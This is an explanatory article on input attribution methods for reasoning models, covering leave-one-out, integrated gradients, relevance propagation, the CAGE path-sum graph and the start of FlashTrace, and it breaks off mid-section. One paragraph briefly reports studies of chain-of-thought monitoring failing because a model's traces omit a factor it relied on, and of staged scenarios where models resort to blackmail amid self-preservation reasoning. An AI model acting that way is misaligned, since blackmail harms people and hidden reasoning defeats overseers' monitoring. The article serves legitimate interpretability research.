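# Faithfulness of input attribution in reasoning models, with one attribution step and with several

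## What input attribution measures, and why reasoning traces make it harder

Input attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by scoring each part of the input according to how much it influenced that output. For a language model, these parts are words, sentences or paragraphs. People use the scores to find the passage behind a claim in an answer, to look for bias, or to work out why an answer was wrong.

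A model might be given this word problem: "Ann has 12 apples. She gives 5 of them to Ben. Her brother is 9 years old. Apples sell for 2 dollars each. How much are Ann's remaining apples worth?" Before answering "14 dollars", it might write two steps: "Ann has 12 apples and gives away 5, so 12 − 5 = 7 remain. At 2 dollars each, 7 × 2 = 14." Anyone who can do the sum would say that the first, second and fourth sentences of the problem drove that answer, along with the question, and that the brother's age did not. An attribution method will often attribute the answer to the model's own second step instead, which already contains the figure 14.

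The problem as the user wrote it is the prompt. The two steps are the reasoning trace, meaning the text that a model generates between the prompt and its final answer, and "14 dollars" is the answer. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, divide a model's text in the same way. They note that in current reasoning models the trace can make up the vast majority of what the model generates, sometimes thousands of tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

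Language models write one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. In symbols, the model draws token $x_t$ from a distribution

$$P(x_t \mid \text{prompt},\ \text{tokens generated so far}).$$

The trace is therefore output while the model writes it and input from then on. When the model generates the "14" in its answer, its input includes both the sentence about 12 apples and the finished calculation "7 × 2 = 14", and the formula does not distinguish the user's text from the model's own.

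### How the base methods score text

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses the term "base attribution" for the basic operation, which takes a model, one generated token and all the text before it, and returns a score for each earlier token. Choosing the next token is a classification over the vocabulary, so almost any attribution method built for classifiers will work. To save computation, researchers often score whole sentences instead of individual tokens.

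The most direct base method is leave-one-out removal. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of a piece of context $s_i$ as the drop in the log probability of the model's original response $R$ when $s_i$ disappears from the context $C$, with the question $Q$ left in place:

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}).$$

A context of 100 sentences needs 101 runs of the model, one with the full context and one with each sentence removed. Liu and colleagues cut this computation by a factor of more than 300, mainly by scoring whole paragraphs before individual sentences and by using a smaller model of the same family in place of the large one.

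Leave-one-out can underrate repeated information. If a document gives a date twice, removing either mention leaves the other, and both can score near zero. In the question-answering data that Liu and colleagues used, this seems to have mattered little within paragraphs, since the summed scores of a paragraph's sentences had a correlation of 0.97 with the score of the whole paragraph. Reasoning traces are more prone to the problem because models routinely copy the figures they need from the prompt into the trace.

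Gradient methods ask how the output would respond to tiny changes in the input. The plain gradient can go badly wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output that it plainly caused. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

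$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and, for text, $x$ contains the vectors that represent the tokens. In the flat-function example, the formula gives the input a score of exactly 1. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The method requires choosing a baseline $x'$, and for text no choice is obviously neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero vector, while Walker and Ewetz use the vector of the token that marks the end of a text.

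Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many attention heads, and each head assigns weights to the earlier positions from which it draws information. These weights take almost no extra computation to collect, and averaging them gives a simple attribution. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports that such averages are accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others, so its own method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) argues that attention weights describe only how the heads mix information. The weights do not depend on which output one wants to explain, and they leave out the feed-forward layers, where other researchers have found that models store factual knowledge.

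Relevance propagation, the approach of AttnLRP, covers the whole network. It starts with the output value and hands it back one layer at a time, and each unit divides what it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit added a 3 and a 1, and 8 points of relevance arrive at it, 6 go back along the first connection and 2 along the second. The total stays the same from layer to layer, which Achtibat and colleagues call conservation, provided one also counts the share that constant terms take up. Attention needs special rules because it contains a softmax (a function that turns raw scores into weights summing to one) and products of two changing quantities, and Achtibat and colleagues derive those rules. The whole computation costs about as much as one backward pass. Against this family stands an older complaint from Sundararajan and colleagues: two networks that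 compute exactly the same function can receive different relevance scores if their internal wiring differs. (Information flow routes, the basis of FlashTrace, also work through the layers but score how much of each token's vector flows into another.)

Context length probing needs only the model's output probabilities. In *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, Cífka and Liutkus (2022) start with a short stretch of text just before the target token and extend it backwards one token at a time. At each length, they measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's prediction and its prediction with the longest context. A token's score is how much adding it reduces this divergence. Cífka and Liutkus warn that a high score means a token matters given the text that follows it, perhaps because it adds something the later text lacks, and not that it is important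 in isolation. If the trace has already copied a number from the prompt, the procedure reaches the copy first, and the prompt's mention may then add almost nothing. Walker and Ewetz test a different procedure under the same name. They blank out single sentences, as in leave-one-out, and keep only the divergence measure.

Deleting text leaves broken sentences, and a model's reaction to broken sentences may be a poor measure of how much the missing information mattered. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) therefore replaces tokens with plausible substitutes. It picks 30% of the tokens at random, replaces them with predictions from a second language model, RoBERTa, and records how far the probability of the target token falls. A large fall raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers those of the rest. The cycle repeats until the method can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores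 and the target is still among the original model's top three predictions.

These methods can disagree even when none contains a mistake. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline sets both to 0, and the input sets them to 1 and 3. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could arrive, gives each number one half. They concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective". Leave-one-out would give each number a credit of 1, since resetting either to 0 brings the output to 0.

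### Faithful to the model, or convincing to a reader

If the methods disagree, users need a standard for choosing among them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates two standards that people easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Checking whether the scores look right tests only plausibility, and the paper considers a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case.

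In the apple problem, attribution scores can look plausible without being faithful. Scores that highlight the first, second and fourth sentences look right to anyone who has done the sum. Suppose this exact puzzle was in the model's training data, and the model would print "14" no matter how many apples Ann started with. Those scores would then be wrong, though they would still look right. A faithful method would give the first sentence a score near zero, and a reader would probably take that for a fault in the method.

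Most tests of faithfulness remove text and check how the output changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say a piece of text influenced the output if removing it would substantially change what the model generates. By that definition, leave-one-out directly measures the influence of a single sentence, and methods that need less compute estimate it. Liu and colleagues accordingly evaluate their faster methods against the large model's own leave-one-out scores, without human labels. This is a sensible choice, but it settles by definition a question that Sundararajan and colleagues considered open. When they tried to evaluate attribution by experiment, they could not tell whether a bad result came from an odd model, a bad attribution method, or a damaged input unlike anything the model saw in training. Damaged inputs are a concern for every test that deletes text.

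In research on reasoning models, "faithfulness" often has a second meaning: that the written reasoning, or trace, states the model's real reasons. This is a separate question from whether attribution scores are right. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid disease from patient records. They deleted the sentence giving the patient's sex, let the model reason again many times, and compared the diagnoses. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the model almost never named it as a reason in its traces. Traces can also include reasons that have little effect on what the model does. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied staged scenarios in which models resort to blackmail, and found that sentences about self-preservation in the traces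 had little causal effect on the blackmail.

Attribution scores can be correct in both situations. A method that gave the patient's sex a high score would be faithful to the model even though the trace doesn't mention it. So would a method that gave the self-preservation sentences a low score, even though they read like a motive. Much of attribution's appeal for reasoning models is that it doesn't depend on the trace being an accurate account of the model's reasoning.

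### Direct and total effect

Once a model has written a reasoning trace, "the effect of removing a sentence" can mean two things. Suppose we delete "Ann has 12 apples" from the prompt. We can keep the original trace and measure how probable "14" still is. The answer stays probable because the trace contains "12 − 5 = 7" and "7 × 2 = 14", which supply everything it needs. Or we can discard the trace and let the model reason again from the shortened prompt. Without a starting number, the model may reply that the problem has no solution or invent a number, and it will seldom arrive at 14.

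The change under the first procedure is the direct effect of the sentence, and the change under the second is its total effect. Write $x$ for the prompt, $x_{-i}$ for the prompt without sentence $i$, $r$ for the recorded trace and $y$ for the answer. Then

$$\text{direct}_i = p(y \mid x, r) - p(y \mid x_{-i}, r),$$

$$\text{total}_i = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

where the probabilities in the second line average over all the traces that the model might write for each prompt. With invented numbers: if "14" has probability 0.98 at the start, 0.96 with the sentence gone and the trace kept, and 0.03 with the sentence gone and a new trace, the direct effect is 0.02 and the total effect 0.95. The other 0.93 runs through the trace.

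Statisticians made this distinction long before language models existed. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which applies it to the successive actions of AI agents, credits the idea to Robins and Greenland and its counterfactual form to Pearl. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out the general version, in which a treatment affects an outcome partly directly and partly through a mediator, an intermediate variable that the treatment changes. The direct effect is the effect that remains when the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the treatment. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies this to language models, with the problem as the treatment, the reasoning chain as the mediator and the answer as the outcome.

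The part of the effect that runs through the reasoning trace is usually calculated by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect, so it cannot be used to check those two figures. An earlier version of *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* reported that the direct and trace parts added up to the total effect to within about $10^{-17}$. The current version withdraws that number because it measured only the rounding in computer subtraction.

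Which trace one holds fixed also matters. In the apple example, the fixed trace comes from the full prompt and already contains the 12. Bürger and colleagues instead took traces that the model had written without a given fact, inserted the fact into the prompt, and read off the answer at the point where the model had settled on one. The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and about 14% for a note in the record about the drug thyroxine. Nearly all of the influence passed through the trace, even though the traces hardly ever presented the fact as a reason. A prompt sentence can evidently change the reasoning without leaving anything in it as visible as a copied "12".

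These percentages come from two facts, one class of diagnosis and one fairly small model, so they may not carry over to other tasks. The evidence is this narrow partly because total effects take so much compute to measure. Measuring a sentence's direct effect takes one extra run over existing text. To measure total effects, Bürger and colleagues sampled thousands of traces for each patient record and condition, and the paper's experiments used roughly 5,000 GPU hours in total.

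### Why a single pass can miss the prompt sentence

The usual way to attribute an answer to a prompt is to apply a base method once, starting from the answer. The base method scores all the text before the answer, including the reasoning trace. The procedure then sets the trace scores to zero and adds up the scores in each prompt sentence. Walker and Ewetz call this row attribution; a plainer name is single-pass attribution.

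In the apple problem, the token "14" in the answer depends mostly on "7 × 2 = 14", so that step gets most of the score. The model needed "Ann has 12 apples" to write "12 − 5 = 7", but that line is now part of the input. Given that line, the original sentence contributes little to the answer, so it gets a low score. It affected the answer only through the trace, and the procedure deletes the scores on the trace. The fourth sentence, which gives the price of 2 dollars, also gets a low score because the second step repeats the price.

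The base method's low score for "Ann has 12 apples" is correct, because the statement's direct effect on the answer is small. The mistake is to read that score as the total effect and conclude that the number of apples did not matter.

Absorption, the concentration of score on the trace, has different causes in different methods. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation divide a fixed total, so, negative scores aside, a higher score for the trace means a lower one for the prompt. Leave-one-out has no fixed total, but it underrates repeated information, and the trace repeats what the prompt sentence supplied. Context length probing works backwards from the answer, so it reaches the copy in the trace before the original in the prompt. Pan and colleagues, who measured absorption with AttnLRP, regard it as expected in a model where each reasoning token directly conditions the next.

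Whether absorption is a fault depends on what one wants to know. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose "thought attribution", which scores parts of the trace as sources, because a final response is often a heavily condensed version of the reasoning before it. A high score on "7 × 2 = 14" is the right result for someone checking which step an answer rests on, but the wrong one for someone who wants to know which part of the prompt, such as a contract clause or a line in a patient's record, lay behind a decision. For that second purpose, a single pass is weakest when the trace is complete, even though a complete trace is otherwise desirable. It can still work if the model never copied the price into its trace and went back to the prompt for it when answering, because the fourth sentence would then have a large direct effect that a single pass could find.

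The obvious fix is to repeat the attribution. Iterated attribution, which papers also call recursive or multi-hop attribution, first scores the trace from the answer. It then scores the earlier text from the high-scoring parts of the trace, and continues until it reaches the prompt. For example, "14" is attributed to "7 × 2 = 14", that step to "12 − 5 = 7" and the price, and "12 − 5 = 7" to Ann's 12 apples and the 5 she gave away. Each step after the first is a hop, so a single pass has zero hops.

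Iterated attribution links direct effects together to estimate something closer to the total effect, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed. Every link comes from the one trace the model wrote, while the total effect also depends on the traces it would have written if the sentence about the apples had not been in the prompt.

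## Adding up influence along every path through the reasoning trace

Repeated attribution requires a rule for combining the results. A prompt sentence may influence an answer directly, through one reasoning step or through a chain of steps, and often in several of these ways at once. In December 2025, Walker and Ewetz proposed a general method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which multiplies the scores along each route from the prompt sentence to the answer, then adds up the products. CAGE works with any base method because it needs only that method's scores.

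CAGE puts those scores into an attribution graph. Each sentence in the prompt, the reasoning trace and the answer is a node. An arrow, or edge, runs from each earlier sentence to each later one that the model generated, and the edge's weight is the direct influence of the earlier sentence on the later one. Prompt sentences have no incoming edges, since the user wrote them. (Researchers who study the insides of networks also use "attribution graph" for a graph of internal features. Here the nodes are always pieces of text.)

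### Building the graph

For each generated sentence, the base method first scores the influence of every sentence before it. These scores form a table $T$ with one row per generated sentence, where $T_{ij}$ is the raw score for sentence $j$'s influence on sentence $i$. Single-pass attribution needs only the answer's row, while CAGE also needs the rows for the reasoning steps.

A base method that removes whole sentences fills the table directly. For methods that score tokens, such as integrated gradients, Walker and Ewetz average the scores over all pairs of tokens from the two sentences. Averaging gives a decisive number less weight in a long sentence than in a short one. CAGE omits influence among the words of a single sentence because it only allows edges from earlier nodes to later ones.

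CAGE then sets every negative score to zero and divides each row by its sum:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij},\,0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik},\,0)} .$$

Raw scores of 6, 2 and −1, for example, become weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Each generated sentence has non-negative incoming weights that sum to 1. The formula is undefined for a sentence with no positive scores, since it would divide by zero. CAGE adds a row of zeros for each prompt sentence to make the matrix $A$ square.

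### Summing the paths

The weight of a path is the product of the weights of its edges. If an answer draws 0.7 of its score from one step, and that step draws 0.6 of its own from an earlier step, this path gives the earlier step 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Matrix multiplication does the same for the whole graph. The matrix $A^2$ contains the summed weights of all two-edge paths between each pair of sentences, $A^3$ those of all three-edge paths, and so on. Total influence is the sum over every length:

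$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

The series ends because every edge leads from earlier text to later text, so no path can visit a sentence twice. If the model generated $n$ sentences, the longest path has $n$ edges and $A^{n+1}$ is zero. Multiplying the finite sum by $I - A$ cancels everything except $A - A^{n+1}$, which is just $A$, so the formula on the right is exact. (*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a similar sum, also with an exact closed form, for models that reason about images.)

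The formula also removes the need to list the paths one by one. A path from a prompt sentence to the answer can pass through any subset of the reasoning steps, so a trace of 20 steps can have $2^{20}$ such paths, or about a million.

The prompt's shares sum to 1 because each is the probability that a random walk stops at that prompt sentence. The walk starts at the answer and moves to an earlier sentence chosen at random, using the weights in the answer's row as probabilities. If that sentence is a reasoning step, the walk moves again using the weights in that step's row, and it stops when it reaches the prompt. Every move goes to earlier text, so the walk must reach the prompt within $n$ moves. It stops at exactly one prompt sentence, so the stopping probabilities, which are the prompt's entries in the answer's row of $Y$, add up to 1. The entries for the reasoning steps are the probabilities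 that the walk passes through them, and they can add up to more than 1 because one walk may pass through several steps.

Walker and Ewetz also print a one-line sum for a single output sentence $\tau$:

$$a^{\tau} = A_{\tau} + \sum_{i=\tau-1}^{1} A_{\tau,i}\, A_{i},$$

where $A_i$ is the row for sentence $i$. Read literally, with the original rows of $A$, this covers only paths of one or two edges. The prompt's shares then add up to less than 1 whenever a longer path exists, although the paper states that they sum to 1. The line gives the right result if one works backwards from the latest step and updates the answer's row after each addition, which is probably what Walker and Ewetz intended. The closed form $A(I-A)^{-1}$ avoids the ambiguity.

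### A worked example

This example has a prompt of three sentences, p1, p2 and p3, and a reasoning trace of two steps, r1 and r2. The weights below are invented, and CAGE's normalisation has already made each row sum to 1.

| Generated sentence | p1 | p2 | p3 | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | – |
| r2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | – |
| Answer | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

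As in the apple problem, the answer depends mostly on the last step, and the last step depends mostly on the step before it. The first step depends mostly on p1.

Single-pass attribution ranks p3 first with 0.05, and p1 last with 0.02. The other 0.9 of the score is on the two reasoning steps.

One hop passes that 0.9 back by a single edge. The answer's 0.2 on r1 goes to the prompt in the proportions of r1's row, and its 0.7 on r2 follows r2's row. For p2, the total is

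$$0.03 + 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.26 .$$

The same calculation gives 0.16 each for p1 and p3. The remaining 0.42 has moved from r2 to r1 but has not yet reached the prompt. Reading the one-line sum literally gives the same figures.

A second hop distributes the 0.42 according to r1's row, adding 0.294 to p1, 0.042 to p2 and 0.084 to p3, so no influence remains assigned to the trace.

| Hops | p1 | p2 | p3 | Still on the trace |
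|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.302 | 0.244 | 0 |

A different sentence ranks first in each row of the table. Most of p1's final score comes from the longest path, which runs through r1 and then r2. A procedure that stops after one hop misses that path. The number of hops can therefore change which input appears most important, even though the underlying scores stay the same.

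If the output to explain consists of several sentences, CAGE adds up their rows of $Y$. In one of Walker and Ewetz's examples, the model had to list three of the five facts in its prompt, and it listed the second, third and fifth. They then used both methods to explain the last two items. Both gave most of the score to the third and fifth facts, which the model had copied into those items. CAGE also gave some to the second fact, because the first item had influenced the later ones. The third fact received more than the fifth, since its copy was part of the output being explained and had also influenced the last item.

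Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it has already listed to avoid repeating itself. That is plausible, but the first item might also raise the probability of the later ones just by setting the format of the list. CAGE would pass credit back to the second fact in either case.

### When influence can be chained

Researchers had used this arithmetic inside transformers well before CAGE. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the higher layers. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes rollout as multiplying the edges along each path and summing over the paths. Walker and Ewetz cite rollout as a precedent for rows that sum to 1. Rollout's rows already sum to 1 because a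 softmax produces the attention weights, whereas CAGE has to rescale its scores.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* proposed a second rule for the same kind of graph, called attention flow. It treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest flow that could pass from an input to the output. In the worked example, it would give 0.72 to p1, 0.43 to p2 and 0.35 to p3. The order matches CAGE's, but p1 is further ahead and the scores add up to 1.5. Multiplying along paths is therefore an assumption that needs justification.

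Statistics provides one for linear systems. In a linear structural equation model, each variable is a weighted sum of other variables plus an error term. In the standard account, which *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) sets out, the direct effect of one variable on another is the weight on the edge between them. Each longer path contributes the product of its weights, and the indirect effect is the sum of these products. The total effect is the direct effect plus the indirect effect. *Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation Models* (2011) gives the matrix version, which has the same form as CAGE's formula. If a language model's reasoning were a system of this kind and $A$ contained its true coefficients, $Y$ would give the exact total effect of every prompt sentence.

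For that to hold, each weight would have to measure how much the later sentence changes for a given change in the earlier one, and this amount would have to be the same whatever the rest of the text contained. CAGE's weights are instead shares of a total. The second requirement fails when either of two pieces of text can supply the same information. Suppose the trace calculates that Ann has 7 apples left and then repeats the subtraction as a check. Leave-one-out underrates repeated information, so it gives both lines a low score for influence on the answer. Every path from "Ann has 12 apples" through these lines then includes a small weight, which makes its product small. But if we removed "Ann has 12 apples" from the prompt and let the model reason again, both lines would change, and so would the answer.

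Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains why this is hard to repair. Holding all intermediate variables constant isolates a direct effect, but in a nonlinear model no similar procedure isolates an indirect effect. Pearl therefore had to define the effect along a set of paths in a new way, without fixing the variables on the other paths. Leave-one-out base methods measure only direct effects, and CAGE multiplies them as if the system were linear.

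Chaining also assumes that a reasoning step passes on the same information it received. But a step can restate two facts when the answer depends on only one. For example, the model might write "Ann has 12 apples and her brother is 9", and then use only the 12. If that line draws equally on the two prompt sentences and has a weight of 0.9 in the answer's attribution, CAGE gives each sentence a score of 0.45. The brother's age scores as high as the number of apples, even though it has no effect on the answer.

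The graph cannot separate the two facts because it has only one number for how much the answer drew on the whole line. Grouping tokens into sentences is guaranteed to be harmless only if all the tokens in a step draw on the earlier sentences in the same proportions, and in this line they clearly don't. Scoring tokens individually would help here because the "12" and the "9" would have separate rows, but the table would be far larger.

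Even token scores can lose information, and *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) criticises rollout for this. When one token influences another inside a transformer, it contributes a vector with many dimensions, and rollout reduces that vector to a single number before moving to the next layer. DecompX instead keeps a separate vector for each input token and carries them all through the network to the output. It consistently did better than rollout-based methods on standard faithfulness tests for text classifiers. It is unclear how to extend the idea to a reasoning trace, where the model repeatedly turns its vectors into a choice of words.

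Another problem is that most base methods score the exact wording of a step. Suppose the apple problem began with "Reason in French." French reasoning steps would be very improbable without this instruction, so leave-one-out would give the instruction a high score for every step. The steps have high scores for the answer, so CAGE would attribute a large share of the answer to the instruction. But without the instruction, the model would probably have reasoned in English and still answered "14".

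An example from the philosophy of causation shows this pattern. A man is about to press a detonator when a dog bites off his right forefinger, so he presses it with his left. The bite caused him to press with his left forefinger, and the press caused the explosion, but hardly anyone would say that the bite caused the explosion. One event can cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third. CAGE cannot detect such a case, because the product of two positive weights is always positive.

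### What zeroing and normalising hide

Some inputs make the model's answer less probable. Suppose a patient's record mentions a high fever and a negative blood culture, and the model answers "bacterial infection". Removing the culture result would make this answer more probable, so leave-one-out gives it a negative score. CAGE changes that score to zero, the same score an irrelevant sentence would get, so a doctor reading the attribution couldn't tell that the evidence counted against the answer. Taking absolute values instead would keep the score above zero, but wouldn't show whether the culture result counted for or against the answer.

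Opposing evidence can also get a positive score. The trace might read: "The culture was negative. But cultures miss many early infections, so infection is still likely." The culture result makes the first sentence more probable, the first sentence makes the second more probable, and the second supports the answer, so every edge on this path is positive. CAGE therefore counts the culture result as support for "bacterial infection", although removing it and rerunning the model would probably make that answer more likely.

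Normalisation hides how strongly the earlier text determined a sentence. Raw scores of 6 and 2 become 0.75 and 0.25, and so do raw scores of 0.06 and 0.02. A reasoning step that the model would have written for almost any prompt therefore looks as fully explained as one that depends on every word. Similarly, for the model that has memorised the apple puzzle and prints "14" for any prompt, any tiny positive scores that the prompt and trace receive still become shares that add up to 1.

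This can change the ranking. In the worked example, suppose that the prompt really determined only a tenth of r1, and that the rest came from the model's habits. Without normalisation, r1's weights would then be 0.07, 0.01 and 0.02 in place of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Running the path sum again, with the other rows unchanged, gives

$$p1 = 0.063, \qquad p2 = 0.246, \qquad p3 = 0.132 .$$

The first prompt sentence now ranks last instead of first. The three shares add up to only 0.44, and the other 0.56 is not attributed to anything in the prompt. CAGE cannot leave a remainder like this, because the row for r1 must sum to 1.

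Walker and Ewetz justify setting negative scores to zero partly by precedent, citing layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. The precedent is awkward because Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested these and related methods on image classifiers and found that most of their explanations barely changed when the last layers of the network received random weights. Since the last layer makes the final prediction, an explanation that doesn't depend on it cannot be faithful. For one photograph, a positive-only version of relevance propagation produced almost identical explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

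Sixt and colleagues found that the positive-only rules fail because they multiply many non-negative matrices. Under fairly mild conditions, the product sends every vector in the same direction. Guided backpropagation fails for a somewhat different reason. Keeping negative scores does not reliably fix the problem. One version of relevance propagation weights positive and negative contributions separately, but at its most commonly used settings it still converged towards a single direction. Much larger weights stopped the convergence but made the explanations rather noisy. Of the modified methods they tested, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative scores affect each other, passed, and it failed when they removed that interaction.

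Their theorem does not apply directly to CAGE, whose graph is not a stack of layers and has edges that lead straight back to the prompt, but a milder form of the same averaging occurs. With non-negative weights that sum to 1, a later sentence's prompt shares are a weighted average of the shares of the steps it draws on, plus whatever it takes directly from the prompt. In the worked example, p1's share is 0.7 for r1 and 0.42 for r2. Any sentence that drew only on r1 and r2 would give p1 a share between those two, whatever it was about. In a long trace where steps draw mostly on other steps, different answers could therefore receive rather similar explanations.

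### The case for the simplification

Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that CAGE simplifies. They describe it as a "structured abstraction" for tracing influence through generated text, not as a picture of the computation inside the model. They note that linear approximations are common in interpretability research, including in integrated gradients and rollout. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) similarly specifies that words such as "influence" refer only to what the rollout matrices encode, not to how the model's internal states develop.

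Their practical argument is that the path sum becomes unstable without the restrictions. This is easy to check with a simple case. Let every edge in a graph have the same weight $w$, with no normalisation. The total influence of one prompt sentence on an answer that follows $n$ reasoning steps is then

$$w(1+w)^n .$$

With a weight of 0.5 and 20 steps, the total is about 1,660 because there are so many paths to add up. Walker and Ewetz show the same problem with real scores, where nearly all the visible influence went to a generated sentence outside the set they wanted to explain. Normalisation prevents this by keeping every entry of $Y$ at or below 1.

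When they also kept the negative scores, signs flipped repeatedly along the paths, and the influence of important prompt sentences cancelled out. They regard these flips as errors. Some flips may be correct, since evidence against an objection to the answer supports the answer, and in a truly linear system the product of two negative weights should be positive. But the raw scores have no common scale, so their products aren't meaningful, and keeping the signs would not by itself solve the problem. In an ablation, which compares versions of a method with parts removed, the restricted version mostly did better on deletion tests than the versions without normalisation.

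These arguments explain why CAGE needs some restriction on its scores, but they don't show that the restricted scores are right. The sum can be stable and still give too much weight to the brother's age or too little to a negative blood culture. Calling the graph an abstraction justifies leaving out the model's internal workings. It is a weaker defense if the scores fail to predict what happens when a prompt sentence changes, because Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as capturing causal influence. That claim needs experimental support. In their experiments, CAGE usually covered the relevant prompt sentences better than single-pass attribution and also did better on deletion tests.

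## Tracing back a whole span at once: the FlashTrace algorithm

CAGE computes a row of scores for every reasoning step, which takes most of its computing time when the trace is long. FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids computing these rows. It merges the whole answer into one target and scores all the earlier text against it, then does the same with the trace. Each round takes about as much computation as running the model once over the text. But the merged scores no longer show which reasoning step drew on which sentence.

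### The cost of scoring every token

Most base methods explain one generated token at a time by scoring all the text before it, so a trace of $M$ tokens takes $M$ passes. A 100-token prompt followed by a 5,000-token trace gives about 13 million pairs of tokens to score. A method that works through the layers must compare vectors with thousands of entries for each pair at every layer. Pan and colleagues say integrated gradients takes more than 10 hours for a single 5,000-token generation.

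Working with sentences, as Walker and Ewetz do, saves many runs when the base method removes text, because each run can remove a whole sentence. It helps less when the base method scores tokens, because CAGE needs all the token scores before averaging them.

### Information flow routes

FlashTrace builds on IFR, a scoring method that Ferrando and Voita (2024) introduced in *Information Flow Routes*. A transformer keeps one vector for each token. Each layer updates that vector by adding what the attention heads bring in from other positions and the output of a feed-forward network that works on that token's vector alone.

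Each head's part is itself a sum. If token $i$ gives token $j$ the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$, then token $j$ contributes

$$z_{j\to i} = \alpha_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where the value vector $v_j$ is token $j$'s own vector after multiplication by two of the head's weight matrices. IFR treats the attention weights as fixed numbers from the recorded run. It does the same with the factors that the network uses to rescale its vectors. With these simplifications, each new vector $y$ is a sum of known contributions.

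IFR scores a contribution by how much shorter $y$ would be without it:

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z\rVert_1\big).$$

The length $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the total proximity of all contributions to $y$ gives shares that sum to 1.

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how the score behaves. Suppose three contributions add up to $y = (4, 2)$, which has a length of 6.

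| Contribution $z$ | $y - z$ | Length of $y - z$ | Proximity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| (−1, 1) | (5, 1) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third contributions both have length 2, so a score based on length alone would treat them as equal. The third scores zero because it subtracts as much from the first entry as it adds to the second. If it had been (−2, 1), the difference would have been −1, which the formula would have replaced with zero. Very large contributions can also score zero. Removing (8, 4) from $y$ would leave (−4, −2), which is as long as $y$, so a large contribution that others partly cancel may score zero.

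The formula comes from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, which gives two reasons for it. First, a contribution's length doesn't show whether it points in the same direction as the result. Second, a few entries in transformer vectors are disproportionately large, and they would dominate the Euclidean length because it squares every entry.

To explain a prediction, Ferrando and Voita start from the vector at the top of the network and keep only the contributions whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04. They repeat this for the vectors behind those contributions until they reach the input. In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes IFR found consisted largely of attention heads that other researchers had identified by activation patching, which swaps internal values for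 those from a contrasting prompt and observes how the output changes. IFR took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 such examples, compared with a reported 8 minutes for an automated patching method.

### Merging the target

IFR explains one token, so explaining a span with it means repeating the procedure for each token and averaging the results. FlashTrace adds up the vectors first. For a span $S$, the target and the contribution of source token $j$ become

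$$Y_S = \sum_{i\in S} y_i, \qquad Z_{j\to S} = \sum_{i \in S}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j = v_j\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{ij}.$$

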